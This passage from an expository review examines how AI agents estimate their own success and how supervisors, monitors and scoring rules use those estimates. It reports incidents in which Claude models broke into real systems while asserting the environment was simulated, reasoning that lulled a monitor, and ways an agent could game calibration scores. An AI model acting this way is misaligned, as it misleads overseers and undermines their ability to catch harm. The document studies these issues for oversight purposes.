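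The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its errors ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on abusive comments. These inferred estimates depend on the assumption that the model uses the same threshold with and without the accuracy figure.

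Overconfident models didn't always escalate too little. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest inferred estimate, 97%, and one of the two highest thresholds, so it was both overconfident and cautious. GPT-5-mini was underconfident in most conditions and had the lowest threshold. A supervisor who knew only how overconfident each model was could easily have misjudged which one needed closer watching.

Telling a model the cost of errors can bring its threshold closer to the right one, especially if it reasons before deciding. With an error set at four times the cost of an escalation, the correct threshold is 75%. The table gives the share of decisions on the correct side of it:

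| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost given, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost given | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost given and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy figure from the prompt, calculating the expected cost of acting and comparing it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made almost every decision correctly, even on film preferences, which weren't in its training data.

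Training had taught the model to use a probability of success but not to estimate one. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the model kept doing the arithmetic with a made-up accuracy, usually 75% to 85%. It still chose correctly about 84% of the time across all cost ratios, because at extreme ratios almost any accuracy leads to the same choice. At a ratio of four, where the made-up figures fell close to the threshold, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

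### When past outcomes can correct the estimate

A constant bias does no harm if a supervisor uses estimates only to rank results for review. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), clinicians checked a model's judgements about which successive treatments patients had received. To bring the error among the unreviewed patients down to 5%, they had to review 62% of patients when they started with the cases in which the model was least confident, and 82% when they reviewed at random. The study's own scoring method required only 45%, but ranking by the model's stated confidence still saved work without anyone having to treat that confidence as a probability.

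Ranking doesn't determine where the supervisor should stop. She needs outcomes to correct the estimates or move the threshold. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, sets the threshold for trusting the model using a separate set of cases with known answers. She needs few outcomes when failures are common. If she reviews 20 randomly chosen patches and 7 of them work, the standard error is about 11 points, small enough to show that an estimate of 73% is far too high. At $R$ = 3, the loss from those reviews is 20, while accepting the same patches would have led to a loss of 39 on average.

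A correction fitted to one kind of work may fail on another. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. A supervisor who subtracts 38 points from every estimate, because that was right for hard repairs, would send much good routine work to review. When a company gives an agent a new type of task, the company can't determine from its old records whether the agent will be overconfident or underconfident, or by how much.

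Overconfidence is even harder to detect when failures are rare. Suppose an error costs 1,000 times as much as a review, so that the threshold is 99.9%, and the agent claims 99.95% but fails once in 200 tasks. Accepting its work then costs five times as much on average as reviewing it. Yet a record of 100 tasks would contain no failures 61% of the time, and the supervisor would need about 3,000 successes in a row to be 95% sure that the failure rate was below one in 1,000. For a long time, she would have little evidence either way about the agent's estimate. If she has no reason to trust the 99.95%, the rule recommends reviewing everything until the record is long enough, even though this is expensive.

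### When review comes too late or misses the error

The basic rule assumes that review always removes the error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju can assume this because they define the correct answer as the human's own choice, but a person reviewing a patch can miss a bug. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds $r$, the probability that a result is still wrong after review. In the units used above, review is worthwhile when

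$$p < 1 - r - \frac{1}{R}.$$

In the example with $R$ = 3, 65% of the patches are bad. If we keep $r$ in the formula, reviewing them is worthwhile only when $r$ is below about 32%, which means the reviewer has to catch and correct just over half of the bad patches. If she catches fewer, accepting the patches without review is the better choice, so the overconfident 73% estimate would do no harm.

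For actions that can't be undone, such as emailing a customer or deleting a database, the estimate that matters is the one made just before the agent acts. A review of the finished run may explain what went wrong, but it comes too late to prevent it. Overconfidence just before such an action is especially dangerous because a mistake can do serious harm and the supervisor won't get a second chance to catch it. A rule that requires approval for every such action avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the estimate.

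The answers most likely to be wrong aren't always the ones most worth reviewing. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking answers for review by the chance of an error, its impact, the cost of the review and whether a reviewer could act on the error. In a test that allowed review of 20% of the answers, this ranking performed almost the same as ranking by risk alone on one measure of the remaining harm. It did better on a second measure, which depended on the researchers' assumptions about which kinds of error a reviewer could act on.

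### With a fixed number of reviewers

A team that can review only 20 results a day will review 20 regardless of the estimates. If all the results come from one agent with a constant bias, the bias doesn't change which 20 the team picks.

Differences in overconfidence matter when several agents share the same reviewers. Suppose each of the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment submits 100 patches and gives every patch its mean post-run estimate of success: 73% for GPT, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude. If the team can check only 100 patches and starts with the lowest estimates, it checks Claude's and finds 73 failures, compared with an average of 72 if it chose patches at random. Gemini's patches contain 78 failures, but they come last because its estimates are the most inflated. Recalibrating each model separately would put Gemini's patches first.

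Overconfidence can also lead a manager to hire too few reviewers. If an agent estimates that its patches have a 73% chance of success, she would expect 27 of every 100 to fail. If she hires enough people to check 27 and 65 fail, at least 38 bad patches get through, even if the agent ranks the patches perfectly by risk.

When reviewers are busy, each review also delays the next one. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts this delay in the cost of a review, so a longer queue raises the risk of error needed to justify a review. In the example with $R$ = 3, suppose the delay doubles the cost of a review from 1 to 2. The chance of being right above which a patch should be accepted then falls from 67% to 33%. Accepting a patch with a 35% chance of being right has an average cost of 1.95, slightly less than the cost of reviewing it, so the estimate of 73% again leads to the right choice.

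Underconfidence does more harm under the same conditions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who grows less reliable as escalations accumulate, so the best threshold for escalating depends on how many cases the system has already sent. An agent that escalates work it could have done safely wastes a review and also makes the reviewer more likely to miss an error in someone else's work.

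### Stopping during a run

The decisions so far concern a finished result or a single action, but an agent could also escalate halfway through a task. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when a small "junior" model should hand a task to a stronger "senior" one.

Let $p_t$ be the probability, at step $t$, that the junior will succeed, and let $s$ be the senior's chance of success. Handing over costs 1, a wrong final answer costs $R$, and finishing the run would cost the junior a further $m$. Handing over costs $1 + (1-s)R$ in total, and carrying on to the end costs $m + (1-p_t)R$. The junior should hand over when

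$$p_t < s - \frac{1-m}{R}.$$

If the senior never fails and the rest of the run costs nothing, the threshold is again $1 - 1/R$. It is lower when the senior is less reliable and higher when the rest of the run is long and expensive.

This simple rule considers only two options, handing over now and carrying on to the end. It ignores a third, which is to take one more step and see. Shaikh simulated runs of 40 steps in which the junior succeeded 60% of the time, the senior 90% of the time, and each step gave some evidence about how the run would end. The simple rule's threshold was 83% at the first step, above the junior's starting chance of 60%, so it handed over most tasks almost immediately. The optimal rule kept its threshold between 2% and 8% during the run and raised it to 75% only at the end, since another step cost little and brought new evidence:

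| | Tasks handed over | Correct answers | Running cost, as a share of the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 68% | 93.4% | 12.9% |
| Optimal rule | 40% | 96.0% | 11.1% |

Waiting for another estimate helps a supervisor only if the evidence improves. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the mid-run estimates for Claude separated successes from failures no better than chance. With estimates like these, a supervisor gains nothing by waiting for the next one, and would do better to decide at the start or check the finished work.

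Shaikh also proves that, at the simple rule's threshold, wrong estimates add a loss of at most $R$ times the average gap between the estimate and the true probability. In the earlier example, the gap was 0.38. With $R$ = 3, the limit is 1.14 and the actual loss was 0.95. With $R$ = 4, the limit is 1.52 and the actual loss was zero. The proof therefore supports Shaikh's advice to improve the estimates before refining the rule, but it doesn't mean that every improvement will reduce the loss.

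The worst case is a failure that looks like a success. When Shaikh raised the share of simulated failures with the same signals as successes from zero to 30%, correct answers fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The junior also asked for help in 37% of tasks instead of 47%, although it needed more help.

A small test with real models used 257 short programming exercises, with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B as the junior and the 7B version as the senior. The estimate was calculated from the junior's token probabilities, using a formula fitted to runs with known outcomes, rather than by asking the model. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of the answer to 0.76 at the end. Handing over as soon as the estimate fell below 50% raised the share of correct programs from 62.3% to 74.7%. On average, the junior had written 29% of its answer when it handed over, and the two models together produced slightly fewer tokens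 than the junior would have alone. Waiting until the junior had finished gave about the same accuracy as handing over early, but used 41% more tokens than the junior alone.

The saving in money would be smaller than the saving in tokens, because the comparison counts tokens from the larger and smaller models equally. The test also used a fixed threshold, so it didn't test the optimal rule, and it covered single answers by small models, not long runs with tools. For agents' stated confidence, the nearest evidence is the experiment that ended runs at the first answer of "impossible", which saved tokens but also stopped some runs that would have succeeded.

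In Shaikh's test, the senior model solved 80.9% of all the exercises but only 54 (56%) of the 97 that the junior failed, because the two models tended to fail on the same ones. A rule that used 80.9% as the senior's chance of success would therefore escalate too many of the hard exercises. Even with perfect knowledge of when the junior would fail, the pair could have solved at most 83.3% of the exercises.

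## How people and automated monitors respond to an agent's confidence

The escalation rules assume that a supervisor gets a probability and compares it with a threshold. Often the supervisor gets only a few paragraphs of explanation, a passed test or a row of tick marks, and has to judge from these how likely the work is to be right. Even a model with a good internal estimate may fail to convey it.

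### What people read into an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much gets lost. They took a model's confidence from its token probabilities and had the model explain its answer. People who saw the question and the explanation, but not the probability, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Across two experiments, 301 people took part. The models are old by now. This is how well each side separated right answers from wrong ones in the first experiment:

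| Model and questions | AUROC, model's probabilities | AUROC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People also overestimated how often the models were right, though the choice of questions may have exaggerated this. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right most of the time would estimate its accuracy better on ordinary questions. The choice of questions can't explain the gap in AUROC, because both columns cover the same questions.

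The second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. "I am not sure" lowered people's estimates of the chance that the answer was correct, as it should. But people also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a statement of only the answer and how sure the model was. The extra text didn't help them spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

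Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates from cases where the wording matched the model's probability. Calibration and discrimination both improved. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better one. When people rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. An honest "I'm not sure" is therefore most useful to a supervisor who can run a test or ask an expert.

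*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items that were escalated to people because a model had low confidence in its answers. The model was wrong on 76 of them, so its low confidence did help identify errors. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 points on the items the model had got right, but on the items it had got wrong, the gain was 5 points and not statistically significant.

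### Checking an agent's work

In two experiments from 2026, people checked agents' work while seeing signs of success rather than stated probabilities. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent on six Python tasks. The agent's code was correct for two tasks, failed the visible checks for two, and for the other two contained a defect that the checks didn't catch. The instructions included a warning that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

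People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a usable outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed a defect. They spent 5.8 minutes when they missed one and 10.8 minutes when they fixed one, though fixing a defect itself takes time.

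A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a failed check, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. If the effect is real, supervisors could be least prepared for a hidden error after a long run of good results from an agent.

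In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display closer to a self-estimate. Twelve people judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. For half of their tasks, the display listed the task's requirements and marked each one as met, unknown or contradicted. The marks reflected the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent was wrong to think it had met it.

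People judged 73% of the answers correctly with the ordinary display and 77% with the marks, a difference of two judgements out of 48. Their confidence changed more:

| Answers that people accepted | Confidence, ordinary display | Confidence, with the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.05 out of 7 | 4.71 |
| Wrong | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the ordinary display, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones. That difference, a useful warning, disappeared with the marks. The sample is small, and the confidence interval for the rise in confidence in wrong answers only just excludes zero. One participant said of the agent that "it's 100% confident [with] the check mark", which suggests that readers can take a mark that leaves no room for doubt as a sign of certainty.

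Experienced developers also take these shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review, describes some who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume code is correct once it passes its unit tests.

### Reports after the work

A supervisor used to working with people will usually trust a colleague's account of a finished job more than the forecast made before it, because the colleague now knows which parts went badly. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots also learn about their own performance by doing a task. In three of its five studies, people and chatbots predicted their scores after a short practice round and estimated them again at the end, without seeing the correct answers.

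The clearest contrast came from a game of guessing what 20 sketches showed. People predicted they would get 13.1 right, got 12.4 and afterwards estimated 12.9. ChatGPT predicted 13.2, got 12.5 and then estimated 16.1. Gemini predicted 10.0, got 0.9 and then estimated 14.4.

Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article from the researchers' university, reports that only the people seemed able to adjust. The full results are more mixed. The table gives the average distance between estimated and actual scores, before and after the task:

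| | 20 sketches | 22 trivia questions | 30 questions about a university |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95 → 2.36 | 3.51 → 3.72 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 1.47 → 3.67 | 3.39 → 3.42 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10 → 13.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 2.15 → 1.44 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 2.50 → 2.07 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

People improved significantly on the sketches, marginally on the university questions and not at all on the trivia. Haiku improved both times. ChatGPT and Gemini never improved and mostly got worse. Forecasts weren't always overconfident, since people's were about right for the trivia and Sonnet's were slightly too low in both of its studies.

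Misreading an agent's report can be expensive even if the supervisor reasons well. How far she should raise her estimate when she hears "this works" depends on how often she would hear the same words about bad work:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{claim})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{bad})}$$

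Suppose 35% of results are good. A human colleague says "this works" for 90% of the good results and 30% of the bad ones, so the claim raises the probability that a result is good from 35% to 62%. An agent says it for 90% of the good results and 80% of the bad ones, so its claim raises the probability only to 38%. A supervisor who treats the agent's report like the colleague's will be 24 points too confident. Oppenheimer points out in Bittel's article that a colleague who frowns or answers slowly reveals some doubt, and the supervisor loses these clues with an agent.

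The comparison between people and chatbots has several limits. The chatbots dated from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and they answered short questions instead of doing long tasks. An agent that runs tests gets evidence about its work that these chatbots did not have, although seeing a finished patch brought no detectable improvement in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. The people were paid online participants, not professionals judging work in their own field. Repeated conversations with one chatbot are less independent than answers from different people, so the differences may look more certain than they are.

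### Approvals and interruptions in practice

Deployed systems still rely heavily on human judgement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 such systems. Of these, 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users' oversight of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between user messages) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. However, part of the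 rise in automatic approval may come from users changing a default setting, and experienced users may interrupt more because they bring harder tasks.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

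The logs can't establish calibration, because they contain no stated probability to compare with the outcome. Two agents could each ask for help on 5% of simple tasks and 10% of complex ones, even if one asked only when it would otherwise have failed and the other chose at random when to ask. To tell them apart, someone would have to find out what happens when each agent continues without an answer.

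Claude's reasons for stopping don't clearly indicate doubt about success either. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, and to clarify a vague request, get credentials or ask for approval in another 36%. An agent could have any of these reasons to stop and still be certain that it can do the job. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories, so the figures also depend on how it interpreted the sessions.

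Interruption rates also depend on product design. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that only about 7% of chats in its auto-review mode interrupt the user. In that mode, a separate classifier checks the actions that need judgement and blocks about 4% of them. The agent gets an explanation and can try another approach before the user is interrupted. A session without interruptions may therefore mean that the agent found an action the classifier allowed, regardless of how confident it was.

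### When the reviewer is a model

Automated monitors, language models that read agents' trajectories and flag dangerous actions, can also rely too heavily on an agent's own claims. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

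Anthropic later used one of its monitors to review the record. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it couldn't see the model's written reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to treat the activity as permitted.

Reviewers must decide how much weight to give an agent's claim that "This is a simulation", just as they must with its estimates of success. Mythos 5's claim deserved little weight. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model single tool outputs without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Analyses of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

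People at Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In its first account, in July, the company said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's statements.

### Should reviewers see the agent's confidence?

One response is to hide the agent's reasoning and self-estimates from whoever reviews its work. That would have helped with Mythos 5, but it can also hide evidence of harm. In another of the four incidents, an internal research model noticed that it had caused harm and wrote this down. The same monitor would have caught that incident, but probably only because of what the model wrote, since the monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results.

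Mythos 5's reasoning made its actions look safer, while the research model's reasoning made its actions look worse. A monitor could review each run twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and escalate if either review raises an alarm, so that reassuring reasoning couldn't cancel a warning. On Anthropic's figures, this would probably have caught both incidents. It would also produce more false alarms. If each review wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs, the pair will wrongly flag between 2% and 4%. Tests on runs where something did go wrong can't show whether that rate is acceptable.

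A human reviewer could likewise check the result first and then look at the agent's estimate. Steyvers and colleagues found that wording that matched the model's probabilities helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which is a reason not to hide the estimate altogether. The reviewer could also see a recalibrated figure instead of the agent's own. But when estimates are as uninformative as those for GPT-5.2-Codex's patches, the reviewer would lose almost nothing by seeing neither figure.

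## Which measures suit an agent's predictions about itself

A supervisor can use an agent's estimates to accept or reject results, choose which results to review, set a budget or stop a run. Estimates that are good enough for one of these decisions can be useless for another. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, therefore choose the measure to fit the decision. They ask whether the user judges each case on its own or can act on only a fixed number of cases, and whether she knows her threshold in advance. Researchers mostly don't choose measures this way. In a survey of 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, the most common measure at two of them was accuracy, which fits a decision only if false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. With agents they seldom are, since a bad patch that reaches customers usually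 does far more harm than a needless review.

### Accepting or rejecting a result

If the supervisor knows what an error costs, she can score an agent by the total cost of the decisions she makes from its estimates. As before, a review costs 1, an unreviewed error costs $R$, and she accepts a result without review when the agent's estimate is above $1 - 1/R$. The table shows this score for the three agents from the ten-task example, each of which succeeds on three tasks. Agent A always states 80%, Agent B always states 30%, and Agent C states 95% on its successes and 75% on its failures.

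| | Brier score | Total cost at $R$ = 2 | Total cost at $R$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.46 | 14 | 10 |
| Agent B | 0.21 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent C | 0.39 | 14 | 7 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0 | 7 | 7 |

At $R$ = 10, the threshold is 90%, which falls between C's two estimates. The supervisor accepts C's three good results and reviews the seven bad ones, so she does as well as if she had known the outcomes. B has a much better Brier score, but with its estimates she reviews everything.

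In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) explain how the two measures are related. For a threshold $\theta$, they assign a penalty of $2\theta$ for accepting a result that fails and $2(1-\theta)$ for rejecting one that would have succeeded. These penalties have the same ratio as the supervisor's avoidable losses, which are $R-1$ for an accepted failure and 1 for a needless review. Averaging the penalty over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the Brier score. Half of the Brier score's weight therefore falls on thresholds below 50%, where few supervisors of coding agents work because the loss from an error would have to be less than that of two reviews.

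Flores and colleagues suggest averaging only over the thresholds that are plausible for the job. If the supervisor thinks an error is 5 to 20 times as bad as a review, the threshold is between 80% and 95%. Over that range, C's average charge is zero, and A's and B's are both 0.075.

The logarithmic score is another average over thresholds, but it gives the most weight to thresholds near 0 and 100%. That suits work in which rare errors are disastrous. But if an agent gives itself a 100% chance of success and fails even once, its score is infinite, however well it did on its other tasks. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts received an infinite score in a solar-flare forecasting contest that Dimitriadis and colleagues analyse. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, which clustered at 100%, would almost certainly have received one too.

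When a Brier score is poor, a developer needs to know whether the agent's probabilities are wrong or its estimates don't separate good results from bad ones. Let $w_k$ be the share of tasks that receive the estimate $p_k$, and $q_k$ the success rate on those tasks. Then

$$\text{Brier} = V + M - S.$$

Here $V = \bar y(1-\bar y)$ is the outcome variance, $M = \sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2$ is the miscalibration, and $S = \sum_k w_k (q_k - \bar y)^2$ is the resolution.

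*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives this in two steps. Among the tasks with estimate $p_k$, the mean squared error is $q_k(p_k-1)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2$, which equals $(p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$. Averaging $q_k(1-q_k)$ over the groups then gives the outcome variance minus the resolution. Recalibration can remove the miscalibration term but can't add resolution.

The outcome variance is also the score of a forecaster who always states the success rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses this score as a benchmark, so a forecast is useful only if its resolution is larger than its miscalibration.

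### Why a low calibration error proves little

Expected calibration error (ECE) seems right for a supervisor who wants to take estimates at face value. But when there are few tasks, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a poor score. Suppose 100 tasks fall evenly into ten bins, with true and stated probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Each bin then holds ten tasks, and its success rate will differ from the stated probability by chance. In a bin of $n$ tasks with probability $p$, the average gap is roughly

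$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}.$$

This is about 0.06 in the outermost bins, 0.13 in the middle ones, and 0.10 on average across all ten. The errors don't cancel because ECE uses the absolute size of each gap. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) adds that the excess can differ between models, so it can also distort comparisons.

The chance error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks in a bin, as *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) notes. Reducing it to 0.01 in this example would take about 10,000 tasks. Using five bins instead of ten would reduce it to 0.07 without any change in the forecasts. Before recalibration, the models' estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment had ECEs of 0.19 to 0.77 on 100 tasks, which are too large to be due to chance. But a difference of 0.02 between two agents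 on so few tasks would not show that either is better calibrated.

Statisticians have several partial remedies. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) compares estimators, including some that subtract the expected excess. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a correction on some of the data and measures the improvement on the rest, so noise in the correction can't inflate the estimated error. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) avoid hand-picked bins by sorting the forecasts and merging neighbouring groups until the success rate never falls as the forecast rises.

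None of this fixes a more basic problem. ECE favours an agent that withholds what it knows. An agent that succeeds on 35% of tasks and predicts 35% every time puts all 100 tasks in one bin. Its expected ECE is about 0.04, less than half the 0.10 of the perfect forecaster above, even though its estimates don't separate likely successes from likely failures. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that the problem extends to all the calibration measures known before the one it introduces. Replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes.

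Their own measure removes this incentive for an agent to hide what it knows. It divides the forecasts at a random cut-off, adds up the errors on each side, squares the two sums and averages the result over all cut-offs. An honest forecaster gets the lowest score on average, but only by a small margin. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds, honest forecasts on 100 tasks score about 0.0024, and always stating 50% scores 0.0025. Because the measure gives an agent so little reason to share what it knows, a supervisor still needs a separate measure of discrimination.

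An agent that sees its result after each task can manipulate ECE in another way. Suppose it states 50% on ten tasks and succeeds on seven. If it then states 50% on four tasks it knows it will fail, it will have succeeded on seven of 14 and will look perfectly calibrated. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that no sound calibration measure can rule out every such gain for sequential forecasts. They also construct measures that make the possible gain extremely small, so the result is a stronger objection to ECE than to calibration measures in general.

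### Ranking results for review

A team that can review only a fixed number of results needs those results to include the failures. AUROC averages over every possible number of reviews, including ones the team will never use. Suppose two agents each submit ten results, three of them bad, and the team can review two from each. The first agent gives its two lowest estimates of success to bad results and its highest to the third bad one. The second gives its two lowest estimates to good results and the next three to the bad ones. The second agent has the higher AUROC, 0.71 against 0.67, but the team finds no failures when it reviews that agent's two lowest-rated results and two when it reviews the first agent's.

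When a team knows how many reviews it can do, Flores and colleagues recommend counting what it finds in that many. AUROC is more suitable when the number of reviews varies. Similarly, the correlations that Blandfort and Pawar used for predicted behaviour can help a developer choose which situations to test first. The developer can't use them to decide whether a predicted 5% rate of rule-breaking is acceptable, because that depends on the size and direction of the prediction's error.

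A single AUROC can also combine two abilities that matter for different decisions. In this example, an agent attempts an easy task and a hard task five times each, and two forecasters estimate the chance of success of every attempt:

| | Easy task (4 of 5 attempts succeed) | Hard task (1 of 5 succeeds) | AUROC, all attempts pooled | AUROC within each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster X | 80% for every attempt | 20% for every attempt | 0.80 | 0.5 |
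| Forecaster Y | 50% for successes, 40% for the failure | 90% for the success, 60% for failures | 0.36 | 1 |

X ranks the tasks correctly but can't distinguish between attempts at the same task. Y's average estimate is higher for the hard task than for the easy one, but within each task Y gives every success a higher estimate than every failure.

Suppose a human expert has time for one of the two tasks and will certainly solve it, and the agent gets one attempt at the other. The supervisor needs between-task discrimination to decide which task the expert should take. If she uses X's estimates, she gives the expert the hard task and can expect 1.8 solved tasks, compared with 1.2 if she uses Y's and gives the expert the easy one. If she already has all ten attempts and must submit one per task, she needs within-task discrimination. Y's estimates, which would look worse than chance on the pooled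 figure alone, then lead to two solved tasks, while X's leave her picking at random and solving one on average.

Within-task discrimination takes a lot of data to measure because a task counts only if some attempts succeed and others fail. In the ALFWorld experiment from *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, only 15 to 20 tasks per agent met that condition. Only 7 to 13 tasks met it for both a trained agent and the untrained one, so even sizeable changes between the two were hard to detect.

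### Setting a budget

For costs, coverage is the obvious measure but is easy to satisfy. An agent could get 80% coverage by giving absurdly wide ranges on four tasks out of five and impossible ones on the fifth. The interval score, which *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (2025) credits to Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 work, takes account of width as well. For a range $[l, u]$ and an actual cost $y$, it is

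$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}[y<l] + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}[y>u],$$

and lower is better. Here $\alpha$ is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the range, so $\alpha$ = 0.2 for an 80% range. Each token of width costs one point, and each token by which the range misses costs ten. An agent gets the best average score by putting its 10th percentile at the bottom and its 90th at the top.

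In *BAGEN*, Lin and colleagues scored ranges differently. Their score multiplies coverage (1 if the range contains the actual cost, 0 if not) by tightness (1 minus the width divided by the actual cost, but never below zero), and higher is better. Suppose an agent believes that the remaining cost is equally likely to be 100 or 200 tokens:

| Range stated | *BAGEN* score (higher is better) | Interval score at $\alpha$ = 0.2 (lower is better) |
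|---|---|---|
| [100, 100] | 0.5 | 500 |
| [100, 200] | 0.25 | 100 |

Suppose a task is equally likely to use 100 or 200 tokens. A guess of exactly 100 is right half the time, and then gets full marks under *BAGEN*'s score. The honest range, 100 to 200, is always right, but its tightness is 0 if the task uses 100 tokens and 0.5 if it uses 200. The agent therefore scores better on average by claiming certainty it doesn't have. The interval score penalises the exact guess heavily, because half the time it misses by 100 tokens.

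The same problem arises with smoother distributions. If the remaining cost follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one third of its mean, the range that scores best under *BAGEN* covers only about half of the outcomes. The trained Sokoban model's 47% coverage may therefore partly reflect what its training rewarded. The finding that costs were more often above the models' ranges than below them doesn't depend on the score, so this problem doesn't undermine it.

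*BAGEN* also scores ranges only on runs that succeed. That makes sense for the question "how much more do you need to finish?", but a manager setting a budget should score the ranges on every run, because she pays for failed runs too.

If she needs only a token limit, she can score the upper end alone. For a 90th percentile, she gives a penalty of 0.9 for each token the agent uses beyond the limit and 0.1 for each token it leaves unused. Predicting the true 90th percentile gives the lowest average penalty.

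Token use also varies so much that a few runs can dominate an average score. If an agent's upper limit is 5,000 tokens and the run takes 10,000, the miss adds 50,000 points at $\alpha$ = 0.2. If the limit is 5 million and the run takes 10 million, the miss adds 50 million points, a thousand times as many. Taking logarithms of $l$, $u$ and $y$ first makes both misses add the same amount, $10 \times \ln 2$, or about 6.9. This doesn't change the honest answer, because the 90th percentile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 90th percentile.

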